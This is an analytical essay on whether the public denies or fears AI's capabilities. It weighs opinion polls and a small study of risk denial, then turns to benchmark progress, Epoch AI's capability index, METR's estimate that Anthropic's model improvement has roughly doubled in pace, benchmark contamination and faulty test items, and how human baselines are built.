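Denying AI's capability is also different from denying its risks. Rosenberg is mainly worried about people who underrate what AI can do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligent system, is more concerned with people who play down the danger. An executive who thinks his company's model is brilliant and perfectly safe denies only the risks. Bender rejects the companies' claims about capability but takes the harms very seriously. Some harms require little capability, since a crude program can unfairly reject job applicants if an employer trusts it.

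### Competing explanations of fear

Rosenberg thinks people sense a real threat and look away from it. They may instead have looked at AI and objected to what they saw. Schneier on Security (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, distinguished "doomsayers", who fear a future catastrophe, from "reformers", who object to harms that are already happening. The reformers' examples included racist policing, hiring software that marks down women's résumés, and powerful states automating military interventions. They object largely to who controls the technology and who suffers from it.

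People may also be afraid because AI is dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Ignorance of the technology can't explain their alarm. Their alarm doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, since established companies may have commercial reasons to want regulation, but it makes it hard to dismiss fear of AI as outsiders' misunderstanding.

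A fourth explanation is the loss of status or livelihood. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scholarly version of the status argument, in which AI would displace human intelligence much as Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, Darwin made us one animal among others, and Freud argued that we aren't masters of our own minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. Loss of livelihood is more ordinary and may affect different people. A translator can lose her income without caring about humanity's place in the universe, while Shahar says that the chief executives she meets aren't afraid of going hungry.

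Finally, people may have inherited the fear from stories much older than computers, such as *Frankenstein*, in which a made being turns on its maker. The psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch argued in 1906 that automata seem uncanny because we are unsure whether they are alive. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI. But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, so one person can have two of these fears at once.

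### What the surveys show

Most Americans don't seem to think AI has stalled. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May found the pace faster than they had expected. A slight majority said the same in March in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

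People who say AI is advancing "too quickly" may not think it is advancing quickly, because someone who dislikes AI may find any progress excessive. The answers to the question about expectations are better evidence, and they count against Rosenberg's claim that the public thinks AI is faltering. However, all three polls came after his essays, so he may have been right about late 2025. The closest evidence of a public belief in a bubble is another Economist/YouGov poll from February, in which majorities said that companies were investing too much in AI (YouGov, 2026). But people could say that because they dislike what the companies are building.

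Younger adults are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society, but they also rate its abilities more highly. Pew Research Center found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May and June, 48% of adults under 45 rated AI about as good as humans or better at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31% of older adults (YouGov, 2026). This pattern fits the view that fear of AI goes with belief in its abilities better than the view that fear makes people belittle it. But the polls compare groups, so they can't show that the same individuals hold both opinions. Younger adults also use chatbots more, so they may simply know more about them.

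The public's opinion of AI's ability isn't very stable either. In that poll, adults in both age groups were more likely to say AI is worse than humans than to say it is better. In another poll, YouGov asked who was better at thinking, and AI came out four points ahead of humans and one point ahead of the average college professor. A pollster could make the public appear to overrate or underrate AI by choosing the question.

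When people are asked about specific uses of AI, their answers fit reasoned objection better than denial. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Respondents were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but largely wanted a person to review its work. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with its use and 30% were comfortable. About half expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, which a patient can believe while also believing that AI diagnoses better than doctors do. The wish for human review is more ambiguous, since some patients may want it because they expect AI to make mistakes.

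Trust varies in a similar way. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI with several things. 45% answered "not much" or "not at all" for providing accurate information, 52% for creating original ideas, and 64% for making ethical decisions. The figure for original ideas partly supports Rosenberg's claim that people doubt machine creativity, although the distrust could also reflect worries about copying.

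Respondents to Pew Research Center's February survey also distinguished AI's usefulness from its social effects, so their views are hard to describe as dismissal. Thirty percent said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. But 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

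Fear of catastrophe is widespread too. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. If stories of rebellious machines were the main source of fear, we would expect more people to worry about the models acting on their own. These answers show that many people think AI is capable of serious harm, though they don't establish how dangerous it is.

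Public concern about AI doesn't follow capability closely, though it may have responded to one conspicuous jump in capability. Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The large rise followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, while the models have improved enormously.

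The average stayed flat while the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Grief over the loss of cognitive supremacy ought to affect both parties. Between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump returned to office, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI also rose among Democrats, from 54% to 74%, and fell among Republicans, from 70% to 61%. Some of what pollsters record as concern about AI may be concern about who is in charge of it. These figures also can't rule out that people are copying their party's politicians.

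Concern about jobs also matters. In June, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Worry about jobs might make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who already dislike AI might expect the worst about jobs.

Experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports Stanford HAI's finding that 73% of US experts viewed AI's impact on the job market positively, against 23% of the public. The question is about whether the effects will be good, not about what AI can do, and someone who thought AI was useless would expect it to have hardly any effect on jobs. The experts may know more, but they may also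 expect to benefit. A conflict of interests would explain the figures at least as well as denial would, and the figures don't show which side is right.

### An exploratory study of risk denial

Surveys like these rarely measure denial directly. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson tried to in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (2026), although they studied denial of AI's risks rather than its capabilities. They asked 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration to rate eight statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Each participant then read about one of three invented crises: a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data by an AI system, or a blackout caused by AI. The participants rated the statements again and gave an interview, then read a related newspaper headline before a third round of ratings and a second interview.

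These are the average ratings for the four statements on which the study reports a significant change.

| Statement | Before | After the scenario | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Stricter regulations are necessary | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

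Meier and colleagues had assumed that people would tend to deny the risks, but they found what they call reluctant acceptance. Participants knew about manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs, but put these worries aside because they felt powerless. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. The high initial ratings for privacy risks and regulation in the first column of the table support this interpretation, because people in denial about risk would be unlikely to give them.

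The changes after the scenario are much weaker evidence. Every scenario was negative, no control group read a neutral one, and participants could probably guess what the interviewers were looking for. (The averages also look like those of 12 people, since 13 whole-number ratings can't average 3.50.) A convenience sample this small can't show how common resignation is in the population. But it does suggest that someone can believe in the threat and still fail to prepare, a possibility Rosenberg overlooks. Mounk similarly admits that he is convinced AI's importance is underhyped but finds it hard to act on that conviction.

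### Why a motive doesn't show that a belief is false

Suppose Rosenberg is right and many critics are driven by fear. What follows about AI? Very little, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose you think it equally likely that AI progress has stalled or hasn't. A disinterested critic would say "it has stalled" 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false. When she says it, the probability that progress has stalled rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If you then learn that she is terrified of AI and would have said it 90% of the time either way, the probability returns to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. Her fear makes her claim useless as evidence, but you would still need evidence about AI itself to conclude that progress is continuing.

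Motives therefore matter most when we have to take someone's word. If a critic has published a test that anyone can repeat, her motives hardly matter. Motives are also easy to find on every side. Rosenberg runs an AI company, Shahar teaches people to use AI, and Bender has a book to sell. Stevens writes for a centre that professes the "enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so he has the motive that Rosenberg's theory predicts, but his distinction between denialism and denial is still correct.

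A theory can hurt people's pride whether or not it is right. Freud named the first three displacements on Cambria and colleagues' list. He included his own theory and suggested that injured self-love explained some of the resistance to psychoanalysis. Copernicus and Darwin turned out to be right, while many of Freud's claims have fared badly. People whose pride is hurt can also have good arguments. Astronomers sensibly objected to Copernicus that the nearer stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and nobody could see them do so. The shift was too small for their instruments, and astronomers didn't measure it until the 1830s.

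### When every objection counts as a symptom

Shahar says that people in denial keep repeating that AI's work "still requires human judgment", but she then concedes that they are right. She also treats hunting for AI's errors as a symptom of denial, although any careful tester looks for errors. Her approach therefore counts even a critic's correct observations as evidence of denial.

The study by Meier and colleagues has a milder form of the problem. One participant said he would rather pay a person to spend half a day thinking about a project than have a machine generate it, and the researchers call this status quo bias. Another expected AI to benefit his work and saw no significant risk, which they call optimism bias. They also attribute confirmation bias to participants who kept their initial anxieties. Each label may be accurate, but the interviews give no independent way to tell a bias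 from a preference or a reasonable judgement.

The full grief model is even more flexible. *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, an essay in Noema by the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, uses Kübler-Ross's stages to classify Western theories of AI. The stages may be useful for sorting opinions, but as an explanation they can fit almost any reaction. Critics who dismiss AI are in denial, those who protest are angry, those who want regulation are bargaining and those who despair are depressed, so only agreement counts as healthy. Karl Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis, that its followers could explain any behaviour and its opposite.

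By the earlier calculation, a reaction that is equally likely whether or not someone is in denial can't be evidence of denial. In the survey results, younger adults are more worried than older adults and rate AI's reasoning more highly, which seems to count against the idea that fear produces dismissal. A defender of that idea could explain this away by saying that older adults are so deep in denial that they no longer feel the fear. To rule out that explanation, the defender would have to say beforehand what denial predicts that ordinary disagreement doesn't, for example that professionals rate AI's work lower after a reminder of its successes in their own field.

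## How fast machines have reached human scores

Rosenberg's accusation of denial rests on the claim that AI kept improving while its critics said it had stalled. Anyone can check that claim without guessing at the critics' motives. The table shows how quickly machines have caught up with people on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Launch | Human baseline | Best score at launch | Human score passed | Latest score |
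|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming the object in a photo, with five guesses) | 2010 | about 95% | about 72% | 2015 | about 99% |
| SuperGLUE (understanding English text) | May 2019 | 89.8 | about 71 | January 2021 | about 91 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | 43.9% | December 2023 | above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | 81.2% | about 39% | 2025 | 93.0% |
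| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | January 2025 | none | about 5% | – | up 30 points in a year |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | March 2025 | about 60% (average person) | below 5% | early 2026 | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | none | about 5% | – | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| SpireClimb (a strategy video game, hardest setting) | October 2026 | about 85% (estimate for top players) | 20% | not yet | 20% |

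The launch scores and human baselines for the older tests come from figures their creators published. Stanford HAI gives the latest GPQA Diamond score and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives that exam's starting score. The SpireClimb figures come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

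Machines took about five years to outscore people on ImageNet, less than two on SuperGLUE, more than three on MMLU, one to two on GPQA Diamond and about one on ARC-AGI-2. These times are getting shorter, though not steadily.

Progress has sped up more than the dates alone show, because the newer tests started out harder for machines. The remaining gap at launch was about 24% on ImageNet, 71% on MMLU, 75% on GPQA Diamond and over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. So machines closed a small gap in five years and a much larger one in about a year. However, the human baselines come from different groups of people, and it is easier to beat the average puzzle-solver than scientists in their own field.

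Two of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, have no human baseline. Few people, if any, could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, since its questions come from so many fields. FrontierMath's problems take experts hours or days, and those in Tier 4 are the hardest. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 probably does better than any one mathematician would in a reasonable time, but nobody has measured how mathematicians do on it.

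SpireClimb shows how much models' results depend on the difficulty of the test. Models play the card game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, as a person would. At the basic difficulty, the best of them went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs within six months. At the hardest, the best model wins 20% of runs, while top human players win about 85%.

### Physical tasks

All eight tests involve things a computer can do without a body. Machines are much further behind at physical work. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, although they reach 89.4% on RLBench, a test of handling objects in simulation. Most of the difference probably arises because a simulation is more predictable than a home.

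A newer figure looks much better. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But production-line work is repetitive by design, unlike work in a family kitchen. The 96% also comes without a human baseline, so a robot that gets one part in 25 wrong may be worse than the person it replaces.

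Driving is the main exception. Waymo reached about 450,000 driverless trips a week across five American cities in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes the early safety records of autonomous vehicles as promising. Most deployments so far are in places with good weather, and people can take over remotely when necessary.

### Whether progress stalled after GPT-5

No single benchmark is a good test of whether AI progress has stalled, because scores stop rising once models answer almost every question correctly and barely move when the questions are far too hard. The best available alternative is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

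The method resembles the one exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2. The expected score is about 12% for a model with a capability of 140, 50% at 150, and 88% at 160. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from published results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough.

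The units on this scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index has no human score, so it can show whether machines are improving but not how far they are from human performance.

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average rise since September 2024, nearly a year before GPT-5, at about 14 points a year. The rate since GPT-5 is slightly above that average, so progress does not appear to have stalled.

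Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, has since raised the record again, to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The record has therefore risen 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. This slightly overstates the pace, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, and Astra's score had risen to 169 by October. Allowing for a similar rise, the rate is nearer 17. Zvi's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so Fable 5.2 may not hold the record for long.

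Small differences on the index mean little. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI recently changed its statistical method to give better estimates of uncertainty. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October, but the new method gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable.

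Other measures also show no stall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared a month before GPT-5, so nearly all of the rise in scores from 5% to 97.6% came after the supposed plateau.

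As with GPT-5, a new model can raise the index without feeling more useful. Zvi, who wrote about GPT-5's reception, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model whose "brain gets smart, but its head gets dumb", and still mostly uses the older Opus 5.5. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer who switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra might reasonably have thought that AI had got slightly worse.

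### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The public index covers models that outsiders can test, but companies have better ones in-house. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to information about these models when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

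METR published its findings on November 5. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the company did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

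METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI contributes about 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without that contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less certain about the 80% estimate, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

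Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, but if they are roughly right, most of the gain is lost before it improves the models. Researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish, or doing extra work that matters less. They may also be overestimating how much AI helps them.

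The main weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that readers can't check its best evidence. In it, METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

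METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress has doubled.

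But Anthropic has also promised stronger safeguards once AI roughly doubles the pace of its progress. In August it said the speed-up was less than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already passed that threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a smaller estimate, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he thinks the benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already treated a one-off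 gain of this kind as one of the two most likely explanations for the spring results. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

Zvi points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace afterwards, can describe the public models, but the newer internal models improve too steeply to fit it well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the data well. A range of 1.4 to 1.9 times the earlier rate therefore seems reasonable on the public evidence.

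The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that METR didn't rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but he gives sceptics no new evidence to examine, so they would have to trust METR.

### A steady frontier and a faster company

Anthropic could double its rate of improvement without changing the public trend, because the trend tracks the highest score from any company. Suppose company A gains 15 points a year throughout, and company B is 10 points behind when it speeds up from 10 points a year to 20. For the next two years A still sets the records, which keep rising by 15 points a year. The trend gets steeper only when B overtakes A.

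Progress at the public frontier seems to have roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of notes begun that year. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and its faster progress sped up the frontier. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The frontier was already moving at the faster rate, so Anthropic was largely catching up.

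This helps to explain why METR gets an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Keeping models in-house can also temporarily hide an acceleration. If Anthropic released every model four months after finishing it, the public trend would have the same slope as the internal one but lag it by four months. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Zvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so most of the acceleration was visible without them.

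dprkay puts Anthropic's current trend at 29 AECI points a year. AECI points may not equal ECI points, but if they are close and Anthropic keeps both its new pace and its lead, the public record should soon start rising by nearly 30 points a year instead of about 15. Fable 5.2 beat Astra by five points after two months, which is about that rate, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

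nostalgebraist also raises the best objection to METR's 80%. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and stayed high, at a time when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later, from the same training methods. METR's case for AI as the cause rests partly on timing, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. It also rests on the fact that the acceleration has lasted. But OpenAI's lasted as well, so persistence doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The redacted evidence might.

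### What rising scores can show

A system's score can rise without any rise in ability if its training data contains the test's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. In 2025, critics said Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, which Meta disputed. Companies can also tune a model to a test's style without seeing its questions. An analysis by Singh and others, cited by Stanford HAI, found that extra training data in the style of the Arena leaderboard improves results on tests derived from the leaderboard.

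Researchers can check for contamination by testing models on something too new to be in their training data. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and the models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch AI's researchers also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but human scores allow a rough adjustment. Mantell and Stewart report that top players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Astra's win rate is therefore about 80% lower than theirs in the original and 63% lower in the sequel. If Astra had relied mainly on what it had learned about the original, we would expect the gap to be wider in the sequel.

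**Faulty questions** usually hold scores down. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions on a test, a perfect solver gets 90%, and a system that scores higher has probably learned the key. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500) had test cases that reject correct solutions.

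Such faults can make AI progress appear to stall when it hasn't. Stanford HAI gives scores on this benchmark of about 73% for GPT-5, 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. These small gains may partly reflect models approaching the highest score the faulty test allows, rather than a slowdown in AI progress.

Stanford HAI also reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the rate across all of GSM8K could be far lower.

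Epoch AI found errors in 42% of its FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. The launch score of about 5% on Tier 4 comes from the original 50 problems, while Astra's 97.6% comes from a corrected set of 43. The comparison is therefore inexact, but the change in problems can't explain the rise. Astra solved 42 of the 43, and it would have scored 84% on a set of 50 even if it had failed all seven additional problems.

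Such audits are becoming more common. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, and Epoch AI now grades benchmarks that other groups built. In October, Epoch rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four others.

Corrections and fresh questions don't fix bias in how benchmark tasks are selected. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that benchmarks lean towards tasks that are easy to score. Karnofsky conceded that designers also pick tests within reach of existing systems.

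This makes some quick saturation inevitable. Suppose machines improve by 15 ECI points a year and designers always pick tests about 15 points too hard for the best model. Within a year, the best model will get half the answers right on each new test. This would happen whether the hardest human work was 20 points away or 200, so we can't infer from a long run of beaten benchmarks how far machines still have to go to match it.

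Selection is a weaker explanation for machines catching up faster than they used to. If designers always chose tests on which machines started equally far below people, and machines improved at a constant rate, each test would last about as long as the one before. Designers could shorten that time by making tests easier, but the table shows that machines started much further below people on ARC-AGI-2 than on ImageNet and caught up in about a fifth of the time.

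People usually answer these doubts by pointing out that machines also do well on fresh, unpublished tests, which is a good response to the worry about contamination. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months of its launch. FrontierMath isn't a perfect example, because OpenAI funded it and has had access to many of the problems. But Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, so it can't have learned the solution from an earlier model.

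Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove the preference for tasks that are easy to score. FrontierMath is private, but its problems have definite answers that software can check. The same preference affects METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. Benchmarks can also understate progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, further improvement can barely raise its score.

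## Whether the human side of the comparison is measured fairly

Every estimate of the remaining gap depends on a human score, which can be as uncertain as the machine's. Stanford HAI puts experts at 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts them at about 70%. Guessing yields 25%. If the gap is measured from that score, a model that scores 75% still has about 11% of it to close using the Stanford figure, but is ahead of the experts by about 11% of it using the 70% figure.

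The 81.2% comes from the experts who checked the questions. Their answers helped to decide which questions went into the test, and this probably raises their score.

### How a human baseline is made

Researchers have to choose which people take the test, how much to pay them, how much time and which tools to allow, and how to combine their results into one score. Any of these choices can change the measured gap between humans and AI, even if the AI stays the same.

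Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get for human comparisons, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Pay also affects how hard those people try. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a few participants rushed, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded those sessions. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try, but it also removes some of the worst human results.

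The choice of which person represents human performance can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine on each level as (human actions / machine actions)². Suppose the second-best person needs 10 actions, the middle-ranked person needs 20 and the machine needs 40. The machine scores about 6% against the first person and 25% against the second. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the benchmark launched in March 2026 with the second-best of ten players as its standard, and by April the foundation was using the middle-ranked one. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%. The foundation changed other scoring rules too, and GPT-5.4's score fell slightly, so the new human standard can't fully explain the changes in scores.

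Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and machines reliably. Romero and colleagues list the faults the review found, including small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and unreported uncertainty. OSWorld's human and machine scores, for example, cover slightly different tasks. Accounting for uncertainty can easily change the verdict. If a baseline of 80% rests on 50 independent answers, its 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a machine that scores 88% hasn't clearly beaten it.

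Wei and colleagues recommend a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how researchers got them to do their best, how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Reporting these details would expose a poor baseline but not improve it, and McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

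### Performance and competence

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied psychology's old distinction between performance and competence to these comparisons. Performance is what someone does on a test, and competence is what they are able to do. He argued, according to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), that the way researchers give a test to people and to machines can make performance a poor guide to competence.

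GPT-5.6 Sol's first results on ARC-AGI-3 show how this can handicap a machine. Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. A person playing under those conditions would have to forget, after every move, why they had made it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol in the company's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

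Test conditions can also handicap people. On LongBench v2, a machine narrowly beat experts who had only 15 minutes a question, even though some of the documents run to hundreds of pages. A model can take in the whole text in seconds. The result shows that machines answer better than hurried experts, but it is weak evidence about whether they understand long documents better than experts do. People also get tired. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that researchers can give an algorithm any number of trials without worrying about fatigue.

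An apparent difference between people and machines sometimes disappears when the conditions are fairer. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found this for a reported difference in object recognition (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*).

Anyone who dislikes a score can easily abuse this distinction by blaming the test conditions. They should have to change the condition they blame and show that the score improves, as OpenAI did.

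### When people disagree with the answer key

Ying and colleagues tested whether people agree with the official answers on nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement. They took 30 questions from each benchmark, recruited 117 people online, paid them $15 an hour, and collected 2,685 judgements, or about ten per question. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on a task about whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%.

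One remark in that task was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is that it is unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

The formula for the remaining gap gives a meaningless result on such a task. For example, people might score 45% where chance is 50%, while a machine scores 90% because it has learned to agree with whoever wrote the answer key. The formula then gives (45 − 90) / (45 − 50), a remaining gap of 900%, even though the machine scored twice as high as people.

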